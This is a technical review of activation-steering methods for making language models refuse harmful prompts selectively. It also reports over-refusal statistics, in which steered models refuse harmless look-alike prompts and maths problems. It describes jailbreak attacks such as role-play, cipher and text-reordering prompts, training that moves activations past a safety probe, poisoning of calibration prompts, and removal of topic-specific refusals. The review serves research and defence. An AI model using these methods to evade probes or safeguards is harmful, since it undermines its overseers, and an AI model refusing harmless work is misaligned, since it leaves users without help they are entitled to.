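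If we ignore the tanh, a threshold of 0.048 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, so activations near the threshold are almost perpendicular to the condition vector. A small change in their angle can reverse the decision.

### Results on seven models

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table shows each model's results without steering, with the refusal vector applied to every prompt ("always"), and with CAST.

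| Model | Harmful refused: unsteered | Always | CAST | Harmless refused: unsteered | Always | CAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
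| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all the refusals of harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers trained it to refuse, refused 76% of the same harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones.

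NeuralDaredevil's maker had edited the model's weights to remove refusals and then trained it further, yet a refusal vector restored refusals almost completely. Lee and colleagues measured that vector on the edited model, so the result does not show that a vector measured before the changes would have worked.

The test was fairly easy. The harmful training prompts were variations on SORRY-Bench questions, and the test prompts came from SORRY-Bench too. The harmless prompts, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, bear little resemblance to harmful ones. The scoring was also generous, since any response containing a word from a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "sorry" counted as a refusal.

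### Combining and reversing conditions

To build conditions for particular topics, Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite Alpaca prompts to involve hate speech, sexual content, legal opinions, health advice or crime planning. They computed each topic's condition vector by contrasting its prompts with those for the other four topics and with the original harmless prompts.

A developer can join conditions with "or", so that the model refuses if any of them is met:

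f = 1 if sim(h, proj_hate h) > θ_hate or sim(h, proj_legal h) > θ_legal, and 0 otherwise

Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the hate speech check is at layer 7 and the legal check is at layer 4. Adding a condition can only widen the set of prompts the model refuses, so false alarms accumulate. If five conditions each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, together they could flag up to 10%.

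Reversing the comparison selects exactly the prompts that the original condition left out. A developer who wants a health assistant can therefore make the model refuse whenever the health condition is not met, without listing every other topic. This also worked on topics that Lee and colleagues had not used to build the vectors, such as gambling and malware, because the rule refuses anything unlike the permitted topic.

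Confining a model to one topic worked better when that topic was further in meaning from the others, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. A condition for hate speech excluded other topics better than one for legal questions. Legal questions overlap more with the other topics, so a single threshold separates them less well. In most of the cases tested, CAST still beat a prompt instructing the model to answer only the permitted topic.

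Rules that add refusals for one topic and remove them for another can interfere with each other. If a prompt meets both conditions, one rule adds the refusal vector while the other subtracts it, and the two partly cancel. Lee and colleagues found that combining such rules could weaken the intended refusals.

### Harder tests by other researchers

Other groups' results are much less consistent. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) began with 50 harmful requests per model that the model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that copied its structure or its harmful words.

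With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B refused 82% of the harmful requests and variants, up from 31%, but its refusals of the harmless look-alikes also rose, from 3% to 29%. Mistral 7B refused fewer of the look-alikes (9%, up from 1%), but also fewer of the harmful requests (68%). CAST was still more selective than steering every prompt, which made Llama refuse 52% of the look-alikes.

Standard ability tests can miss this over-refusal. Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points with CAST. Llama tended to refuse harmless prompts structured like harmful requests, while Gemma 3 4B reacted more to the prompts' words.

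*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on 100 harmful questions disguised by seven kinds of attack. CAST raised the average share of attacks that failed from 48% to 81% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 67% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 25% to 73% in Gemma 2 9B. Protection depended heavily on the disguise. In Qwen, CAST stopped every attack that hid the request inside another task, such as editing a table, but had no effect on a role-play prompt that told the model to ignore ethics.

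In the same study, all three models scored 0% on two sets of maths problems when CAST was on. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the condition misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts. CAST hardly changed how often the models answered the safe XSTest prompts, so testing for over-refusal alone would not have revealed the problem. A grid search separates only the kinds of prompt included in it, and a very different kind can fall on either side of the threshold. The small MMLU losses in *PatchBench* suggest that such a complete failure depends on the settings.

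CAST also performed unevenly on its own topics. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran it on six models with Lee and colleagues' topic data. On crime planning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 82% of the targeted prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Llama 3.2 1B refused 65% and 49%, the same rates as when the vector was applied to every prompt, so the condition was apparently no longer separating targeted prompts from harmless ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sexual content condition had the opposite problem, raising refusals to only about 10%.

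Sheng's and Kasliwal's groups both compared CAST with their own methods and may have tuned CAST less carefully. But a method that works only after careful tuning is harder to maintain across model updates.

A correct detection does not guarantee a good refusal either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that when CAST detected a harmful prompt, the added vector broke the answer into repetitive text. The automated judge counted this text as compliance, which made CAST appear to fail against almost every attack. The paper also compared its own form of conditional steering with a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the model refused 46.3% with steering and 47.5% with the fixed message. If a developer only wants a plain refusal, the detector may provide most of the benefit, and a fixed message needs no refusal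 vector that could stop working.

### Later methods and practical use

Several later methods change how the switch works:

- *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the steering strength with the output of a trained detector. In its tests on reducing toxic text, CAST worked well in Qwen 2.5 7B, but in Gemma 2 2B the condition often prevented steering altogether.
- *FineSteer* (2026) replaces the single condition vector with a subspace, which can hold several directions, and takes its threshold from a low quantile of example scores.
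- *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each number in the activation and each step of the answer.
- *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers flagged requests towards a refusal combined with a constructive alternative.

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, covered in the next section, adjust the steering strength to each prompt. Kasliwal and colleagues removed the switch by building selective refusal into less than 5% of the model's weights. On crime planning, their edited Llama 3.1 8B refused 84% of targeted prompts and 3% of harmless ones, similar to CAST's results on the same model. The edit is part of one checkpoint, so a developer would have to apply and test it again on the next.

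CAST is available as a research tool. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library of steering methods that IBM Research maintains. An accompanying demonstration, *CAST* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues), makes a model refuse legal questions. Neither source reports use in a product. The closest reported deployment involves detection without steering. Google's Gemini uses detectors that read activations to limit misuse, according to research cited in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026).

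### What an update could break

A developer who moves CAST to a new checkpoint keeps the same refusal vector, condition vector and threshold, any of which can fail while the others still work.

If the model's refusal direction has rotated, CAST may detect the right prompts but push their activations in the wrong direction, so that the model answers anyway or produces nonsense. A later section calculates how much this rotation weakens steering.

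If the direction that separates the types of request has rotated, the old condition vector gives harmful and harmless prompts overlapping scores, so no threshold can separate them well.

The threshold can fail even if the ranking is intact. In the earlier example, c was (1, 0), θ was 0.7, and CAST steered (4, 3) but not (3, 4). Suppose an update adds 2 to the second number of every activation, so these become (4, 5) and (3, 6), with similarities of 0.62 and 0.45. The first still scores higher, but both are now below 0.7, so CAST steers neither. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would make CAST steer only the first again.

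No one appears to have taken all three parts of CAST from one checkpoint and tested them unchanged on the next. Lee and colleagues' settings hint that the threshold and layer might need retuning. NeuralDaredevil and Hermes 2 Pro both descend from Llama 3 8B, yet the grid search gave a threshold of 0.065 at layer 8 for NeuralDaredevil and 0.048 at layer 7 for Hermes 2 Pro. The researchers did not swap the settings between the two models, so it is unclear how much the difference matters.

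Better evidence comes from tests of probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations, much like condition vectors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a random prompt of the target type scores higher than a random prompt not of that type. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases when the weights were stored at lower precision, and in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights.

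The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, probes for private information had a drop of that size in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests and only 8% for telling unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones. If a developer uses a separate condition for each topic, an update could therefore break only some of them. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction.

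Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to updated versions of public models. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose to 15%. AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks prompts, changed by less than 0.006 in every main comparison, so checking AUC alone would not have revealed the problem.

Most of the large rises in the false alarm rate came when a base model became a chat model. Among nine updates that were mostly from one chat version to another, the rate at least doubled in two and fell sharply in one, Mistral 7B Instruct 0.1 to 0.2. In that update, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. The two groups of updates also differed in input format, so the kind of training may not fully explain the contrast.

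An update can do more harm to the detector if its training penalises what the detector flags. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model against a fixed probe moved harmful activations across the probe's boundary until the probe flagged none of them. A new probe could still have told harmful answers from harmless ones.

Unlike CAST's absolute cosine, these probes' scores distinguish the two ends of a direction. If an update moves activations past zero along the condition vector, CAST's score falls and then rises again. The update could therefore change both the best threshold and whether the condition should be met above or below it.

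A threshold is easier to repair than a vector. Shire and Kim reset their threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model, which brought the false alarm rate back to 1% on average without new labels. However, the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. When an attacker replaced 1% of them with well-chosen harmful prompts, the reset probe caught under 2% of harmful requests.

Duan used unlabelled prompts to learn a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, which repaired the vector's ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false alarm rate far from its target, so a developer would still have to reset the threshold.

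Neither repair checks the refusal vector. To check CAST, a developer would need to count how often harmful and harmless prompts meet the condition, and how often steered prompts end in a coherent refusal. If either count has changed, it may be simpler to repeat the whole procedure on the new checkpoint, which takes about an hour, than to repair the old parts.

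## Letting the prompt set the strength: AdaSteer and AlphaSteer

CAST either adds the refusal vector at full strength or adds nothing. A prompt that barely meets its condition is steered as strongly as one that easily meets it, while one that narrowly misses is not steered at all. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer instead vary the steering strength with the prompt's activation. AdaSteer measures the activation's position along two directions and uses a fitted line to convert each position into a strength. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a matrix that produces a near-zero vector for harmless prompts and the refusal vector for harmful ones.

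In their developers' tests, both methods stopped most disguised harmful requests with little effect on how models handled ordinary ones. PatchBench, a later benchmark from a different group, found larger side effects.

### AdaSteer: two positions and two strengths

The usual difference in means contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, also sorted the prompts by whether the model answered them. Their rejection direction compares two sets of harmful prompts:

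d_R = (mean activation on harmful prompts the model refuses) − (mean activation on harmful prompts it answers)

Their harmfulness direction compares two sets of prompts that the model answers:

d_H = (mean activation on harmless prompts it answers) − (mean activation on harmful prompts it answers)

Despite its name, d_H points from harmful to harmless. Sorting the prompts this way separates refusal from harmfulness better than the usual contrast does, but it may not separate them completely, because the prompts a model refuses may also be the more obviously harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues used small sets, with 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 for Qwen 2.5 7B and only 5 for Gemma 2 9B. Each model's other sets were the same size.

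AdaSteer measures a new prompt's positions from m, the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answers:

p_R = (h − m)·d_R

p_H = (h − m)·d_H

Two straight lines turn the positions into strengths:

λ_R = w_R p_R + b_R

λ_H = w_H p_H + b_H

To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answers, steered them at various strengths, and recorded the strength that made the model refuse each one. Prompts further from refusal along d_R needed stronger steering, and the relationship was almost linear. For the second line, they took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded the strength that made it answer each one. They then used a grid search to adjust both lines on a validation set that included four popular jailbreak prompts. They also set upper and lower limits on the strengths, because extreme steering can garble the output.

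The full update is:

h′ = h + λ_R d_R + λ_H v_H, where v_H = (d_R·d_H) d_R

The first push makes the model more likely to refuse, and the second makes it more likely to answer. Zhao and colleagues reverse the sign of v_H if adding it does not make the model answer more often. Since d_R·d_H is a single number, v_H is a multiple of d_R. So although AdaSteer uses the harmfulness direction to measure prompts, it moves activations only along the rejection direction.

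For Llama 3.1 8B, the first line is λ_R = −0.02 p_R − 1.2, with λ_R kept between 0.08 and 0.22. A position of −68 gives a strength of 0.16. Every position above −64 gets the minimum and every position below −71 gets the maximum, so the strength varies only across the 7 units between them. AIM, a role-play attack, averages −72, which is in the maximum range. Ordinary instructions average −51 and mostly get the minimum.

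That minimum still pushes the model towards refusal, and the second term has to cancel this push on harmless prompts. The average λ_H was between 0.22 and 0.32 on three harmless test sets and between −0.11 and 0.10 on the attacks.

The second measurement did not work as intended in Qwen 2.5 7B. Average p_H ranged from 40 to 55 across the attacks and from 37 to 43 across the harmless sets, so the attacks tended to lie nearer the supposedly harmless end. The fitted line for Qwen slopes the opposite way from Llama's, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the method's success on Qwen to tuning on the validation set.

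### AlphaSteer and the null space

AlphaSteer replaces the fitted lines with a matrix, Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δh is a steering vector computed separately for each activation, and λ sets the overall strength. Sheng and colleagues wanted Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They computed r by contrasting harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, much as Zhao and colleagues did for the rejection direction.

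To make Δ return zero on harmless prompts, AlphaSteer uses the fact that harmless activations extend far along some directions and hardly at all along others. The null space of a set of activations contains every direction perpendicular to all of them. If Δ responds only to the part of an activation that lies in the null space of the harmless activations, it returns zero for each of them.

The construction starts with a matrix H_b that has one harmless activation in each column. Decomposing H_b H_bᵀ gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how far the harmless activations extend along it. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space. Placing them in the columns of a matrix U gives the projection

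P = UUᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P keeps only the part in the null space, so PH_b = 0. If Δ has the form MP, then ΔH_b = MPH_b = 0 for any matrix M. In practice, the eigenvalues may be close to zero rather than exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. The push on harmless prompts is therefore small but not exactly zero.

The choice of M determines what happens to harmful prompts. Let H_m have one harmful activation in each column, and let R have a copy of r in each column. AlphaSteer chooses M to minimise

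‖MPH_m − R‖² + β‖MP‖²

The first term measures how far the steering vectors are from r. The second penalises large entries, to limit overfitting. The problem has an exact solution:

M = R H_mᵀ P (P H_m H_mᵀ P + βP)⁺

Here ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which substitutes for the inverse when a matrix has none. Fitting took 90 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while training the model on the same amount of data to refuse took 20 minutes.

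In two dimensions, suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0). These all lie on the first axis, so the null space is the second axis, and P turns (x, y) into (0, y). Let the only harmful activation be (4, 2) and let r be (0.6, 0.8). P turns (4, 2) into (0, 2). With β = 0, the solution is the matrix Δ that turns any (x, y) into (0.3y, 0.4y).

The harmful activation (4, 2) then gets a push of r, an activation of (4, 1) gets half of that, and the harmless activations get none. Setting β to 1 would reduce the push on (4, 2) to 0.8r. Because Δ is linear, an activation of (4, −2) would get −r, a push away from refusal.

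The protection covers only directions found in the harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones. When they cut the harmless set to 3,000, Llama answered 58% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 91%. Leaving out only the maths prompts barely affected maths scores, apparently because the remaining prompts covered most of the same directions.

AlphaSteer also has many values to fit. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so Δ has almost 17 million entries at each steered layer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* argues that this makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce.

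The 60% cutoff is also a compromise between defence and accuracy. Treating 99% of the eigenvalues as zero raised Llama's average defence rate from 92% to 99%, but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 84% to 33%. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same construction to models that take images as well as text.

### Results in the original papers

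Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B by applying seven attacks to 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Six of the attacks were the same. For the seventh, Zhao and colleagues translated the requests into languages with little training data, while Sheng and colleagues used PAIR.

The safe prompts in the table come from XSTest and, for AdaSteer, also from OKTest, a similar set. The last column gives the steered model's win rate against its unsteered version on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, so 50% means no change in quality.

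| Method and model | Attacks stopped: unsteered | Steered | Safe prompts answered: unsteered | Steered | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 97.9% | 50.0% |
| AdaSteer, Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.4% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 91.1% | 48.4% |
| AdaSteer, Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 92.8% | 48.3% |
| AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 91.2% | 48.1% |
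| AlphaSteer, Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 48.1% |
| AlphaSteer, Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 98.2% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 48.5% |

(Zhao and colleagues give 38.1% as the average for unsteered Llama, but their results for the seven attacks average 44.6%.)

AlphaSteer also kept maths scores within three points of the original on 100 questions each from GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Adding its refusal vector to every prompt instead stopped at least 99% of attacks, but Llama then answered only 4% of safe XSTest prompts. The matrix therefore stopped slightly fewer attacks but led to far fewer refusals of safe prompts. AdaSteer's second push has a similar role. Without it, Gemma stopped slightly more attacks, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48% to 33%.

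AdaSteer and AlphaSteer each stopped a higher average share of attacks than the alternatives their developers tested. The strongest alternatives to AdaSteer stopped 80% of attacks in Llama, 70% in Qwen and 79% in Gemma. The one in Llama, ROSE, reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 3%. The strongest alternatives to AlphaSteer stopped 84% in Llama, 87% in Qwen and 73% in Gemma.

A competing method's results depend heavily on who sets it up. On Gemma, CAST stopped 73% of attacks in Sheng and colleagues' tests but 34% in Zhao and colleagues'. On the AIM attack alone, the figures were 91% and 8%.

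The scores also depend on the judge. Both groups used GPT-4o and counted an attack as stopped only if the model refused. When Sheng and colleagues switched to Llama Guard, a classifier of unsafe text, unsteered Llama's average score rose from 48% to 71%, and its score on Cipher, an attack that encodes the request, rose from 0% to 100%. AlphaSteer rose to 99% and CAST to 90%, narrowing the gap between them.

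Sheng and colleagues think Llama Guard is the less accurate judge because it marks as safe replies that follow the attacker's instructions but look harmless. But the reply in their example gives only vague advice about encryption and passwords, which would hardly help an attacker.

AlphaSteer also stopped 95.5% of GCG attacks when GCG computed its strings against the steered model. The rate was 57.5% without steering and 79.5% with the fixed refusal vector. This test was harder than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran on Phi-3 Mini.

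The right strength, λ, can be hard to guess. FlipAttack disguises a request by reordering its text. In Llama, AlphaSteer stopped 2% of attempts using one version of this attack when λ was 0.4 and 99% when it was 0.5, the setting used in the main tests.

### PatchBench: side effects on similar prompts

PatchBench tests whether steering can correct a model's known failures without affecting similar harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, removed the unsuitable ones, and ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. They filtered the answers with WildGuard, ranked them by harmfulness, and checked the highest-ranked by hand, keeping 50 serious failures per model. The benchmark tests steering on each failure, along with its harmful variants and harmless look-alikes.

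AdaSteer and AlphaSteer were fitted separately to each of five models. The table shows the share of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes that each model refused, and the change in its MMLU score in percentage points. A dash means no figure was reported.

| Model | Harmful refused: unsteered | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | Look-alikes refused: unsteered | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | MMLU: AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
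| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 1.4% | 15.6% | 5.8% | −2.5 | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% | 77.2% | 73.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% | −11.9 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 88.5% | 87.7% | 2.9% | 34.7% | 26.2% | −5.8 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 87.6% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 13.3% | 5.2% | −4.0 | −10.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0% | 73.6% | 79.7% | 1.4% | 15.8% | 25.2% | – | – |

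Both methods made all five models, including the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout, refuse far more harmful requests, which supports the original claims about safety. The claims about preserving other behaviour are less well supported. Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of the five models that both original papers tested, refused more than a quarter of the harmless look-alikes with either method.

AlphaSteer may have looked better on XSTest because of the type of prompt in that test. In Llama, AlphaSteer's mistakes were mostly on harmless prompts structured like harmful requests, whereas XSTest mostly uses harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. AdaSteer's mistakes in Llama also included many harmless prompts with such words.

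With AdaSteer, the four smaller models refused an average of 85% of harmful prompts and 17% of look-alikes. With AlphaSteer, they refused 80% and 10%. Both methods did better than CAST, with which the models refused 73% and 20%. But CAST lowered MMLU scores by only 1.3 points, compared with 6 for AdaSteer and 7 for AlphaSteer. This is probably because CAST leaves an activation unchanged when its condition is not met, while the graded methods usually change it at least a little.

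Canesse and colleagues' set-up differed from the original ones. They left maths problems out of the harmless training set. They also steered the middle half of the layers with AlphaSteer, whereas Sheng and colleagues chose layers by how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues say that all these methods remain sensitive to their settings, so more careful tuning might reduce the damage. The scoring seems fairly reliable, since WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of a sample of 202 answers.

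### What a later checkpoint would invalidate

No one appears to have fitted either method on one checkpoint and run it unchanged on the next, so any claim about how an update would affect these methods is an inference from how they work.

AdaSteer depends on the scale and origin of its positions. If an update added the same vector u to every activation, every position p_R would change by u·d_R, even if the direction d_R were still correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, a change of +8 would move the average AIM prompt from −72 to −64, reducing its push towards refusal from the maximum to the minimum. A change of −20 would give the average ordinary instruction nearly the maximum push.

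The coefficients also depend on how a developer sets the method up, so a developer can't treat published values as properties of the model. For the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues fitted a slope w_R of −0.02 and an intercept b_R of −1.2, while Canesse and colleagues got −0.0006 and 106.

Refitting AdaSteer would also require sorting the prompts again, because a new checkpoint may refuse some that the old one answered. If safety training has made the model refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, it may answer too few to compute either direction. With Gemma 2 9B, there were already only five answered requests to use.

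AlphaSteer depends on harmless activations staying out of the old null space. In the two-dimensional example, if an update moved a harmless activation from (3, 0) to (3, 1), AlphaSteer would add half of the refusal vector to it. A move to (4, 0) would do no harm, because the activation would still lie along the first axis. With a 60% cutoff, the null space in Llama 3.1 8B has about 2,450 dimensions, so a harmless activation could move into it in many ways. If that happened, over-refusal would probably rise, as it did sharply in the experiment with only 3,000 harmless prompts, where the null space also included directions that harmless prompts use.

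A developer could check for this problem by running stored harmless prompts through the new checkpoint and seeing whether Δh has grown. If it has, the developer can refit the matrix, which takes little time once the new activations are available. The refusal vector r needs a separate test, because Δh could stay near zero on harmless prompts even if r no longer caused refusals.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that does not use a stored refusal direction. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention while writing an answer, compared with while reading the prompt. If the attention stays unusually diffuse, TERM shrinks or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream. On the same three models as the original AdaSteer and AlphaSteer tests, it stopped more attacks on average and caused less over-refusal than the defences it was compared with.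 Because TERM has no stored direction, a model update can't make one outdated, but the layer it monitors and changes still has to suit the model.

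## Removing unwanted refusals while keeping the others

Most of the methods so far make a model refuse more, but models also refuse some harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Projecting out the ordinary refusal direction would fix this, but the model would then answer most harmful requests too. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compute a separate vector for false refusals and remove from it whatever it shares with the refusal of harmful requests. In their tests, chat models then answered more harmless prompts and still refused nearly all plainly harmful ones. Another group later found that the steered models were easier to fool with disguised requests.

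### A separate vector for false refusals

The method starts with the usual refusal direction r. It then computes a second difference in means from pseudo-harmful prompts, which are harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse:

w = (mean activation on pseudo-harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Each average used 128 prompts. The pseudo-harmful prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that even strong models often refuse. Wang and colleagues chose the layer and token position much as Arditi and colleagues had done, and discarded any vector whose removal changed the model's first-token predictions too much.

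Projecting out w alone also removes wanted refusals. Llama 2 7B went from answering 15% of OR-Bench-Hard test prompts to answering all of them, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 46%. Pseudo-harmful prompts resemble harmful ones, so w overlaps with r, and removing w removes part of r.

To prevent this, the researchers subtract the overlap first:

w′ = w − λ(w·r)r

With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to r, so projecting it out leaves every activation's position along r unchanged. Llama 2 7B then answered 66% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and only 3% of the harmful ones. (AlphaSteer uses a similar geometric idea to protect harmless prompts.)

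A small example shows the difference. Suppose r is (1, 0), harmless prompts average (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever an activation's two numbers add up to more than 4. The model then refuses both a harmful prompt at (5, 0) and a pseudo-harmful one at (3, 4). If pseudo-harmful prompts average (3, 4), then w is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. The table gives each prompt's total after projecting out w′, and includes a third, borderline prompt that is also harmless.

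| | Harmful (5, 0) | Harmless (3, 4) | Borderline harmless (4.5, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| λ = 0 (w unchanged) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| λ = 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| λ = 1 (perpendicular) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

With w unchanged, all three totals drop below 4 and the model answers all three prompts. With the perpendicular version, it refuses the harmful prompt and answers the clearly harmless one, but still refuses the borderline one. With λ set to 0.8, it refuses only the harmful prompt, though that prompt's total is now close to 4.

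### Adjusting the boundary

In real models, too, lowering λ gradually weakens refusals. When asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at a λ of 1. At 0.8 it answered but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave instructions without a warning. But at 0.6 it also agreed to outline shop software that set prices by customers' ethnicity and gender.

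Wang and colleagues suggest values between 0.8 and 1 for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Lower values worked for Llama 2 13B because its two vectors overlapped less to begin with. Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training had made this model refuse so readily that reducing its refusals affected harmless prompts first.

The main tests covered five models. The harmful requests in the table are the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public test set.

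| Model | Harmful requests answered: before | After | OR-Bench-Hard answered: before | After | OKTest answered: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 5% | 5% | 60.9% | 74.2% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 6% | 27.3% | 47.6% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 5% | 14.8% | 65.6% | 59% | 65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% | 4% | 5.5% | 26.7% | 67% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5% | 5% | 4.7% | 30.5% | 67% | 66% |

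Scores on two tests of general ability, MMLU and ARC-C (a set of school science questions), fell by at most 1.1 points. Developers can build the change into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

The improvement in over-refusal is less general than the OR-Bench-Hard figures suggest, since the vector came from prompts in that same set. On OKTest the models gained at most six points, and two of them lost one. On 66 difficult safe prompts from XSTest the gains ranged from 1.5 points in Gemma 7B to 29 in Llama 2 7B. (The Llama figure is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give its final score as 42.4% in one table and 57.6% in another.)

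Adding the true-refusal vector while removing the false-refusal one made Llama 2 7B safer but lowered its scores on MMLU and ARC-C. Projecting out a carefully chosen vector therefore seems to disturb a model less than adding one.

### Removing refusals on one subject

A developer may want to remove refusals on one subject and leave the rest alone. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried this with Chinese politics. Their main model was Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba model that reasons before it answers. It refused 92% of 340 politically sensitive prompts.

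Many of these refusals contained no apology or "I cannot". The model gave a government-approved account or changed the subject, so searching for stock phrases would have missed them. The researchers instead had another language model judge five answers to each prompt, scoring an answer z = 1 if it was a refusal and z = −1 if it was not. The prompt's score is a weighted average:

c = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅

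The weights p add up to 1 and are larger for answers the model was more likely to give. A score near 1 means refusal, a score near −1 means a real answer, and a score near zero means the prompt counts as neutral. The weighting may have mattered little, because García-Ferrero and colleagues report using greedy decoding, which normally produces the same answer every time.

They then adjusted the difference in means, d, between refused and answered prompts:

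v = (C + γI)⁻¹d

Here C is the covariance matrix of the activations on answered prompts, which records how much those activations vary in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. The small constant γ keeps the calculation stable, as in ridge regression. The formula shrinks the parts of d along directions where those activations vary a lot. Suppose d is (3, 3) and the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1. With γ = 0.01, v is about (0.33, 2.97), so it points almost entirely along the second axis, where a gap of 3 is more unusual. The most successful version also weighted each prompt by its score and measured activations from the neutral average.

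Steering with this version at 16 layers cut political refusals from 92% to 24%. The model refused 99% of JailbreakBench requests both before and after steering. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point on grade-school maths, but from 77% to 68% on the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro.

Only one of the eight combinations of formula and training data tested on this model gave that safety result. With the other seven, the model refused only 81% to 92% of the JailbreakBench requests. The same method also worked less well in two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% and from 99% to 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues think political and safety refusals are more separate inside the larger model. That is plausible, but the larger model also has a different architecture, so size may not be the cause.

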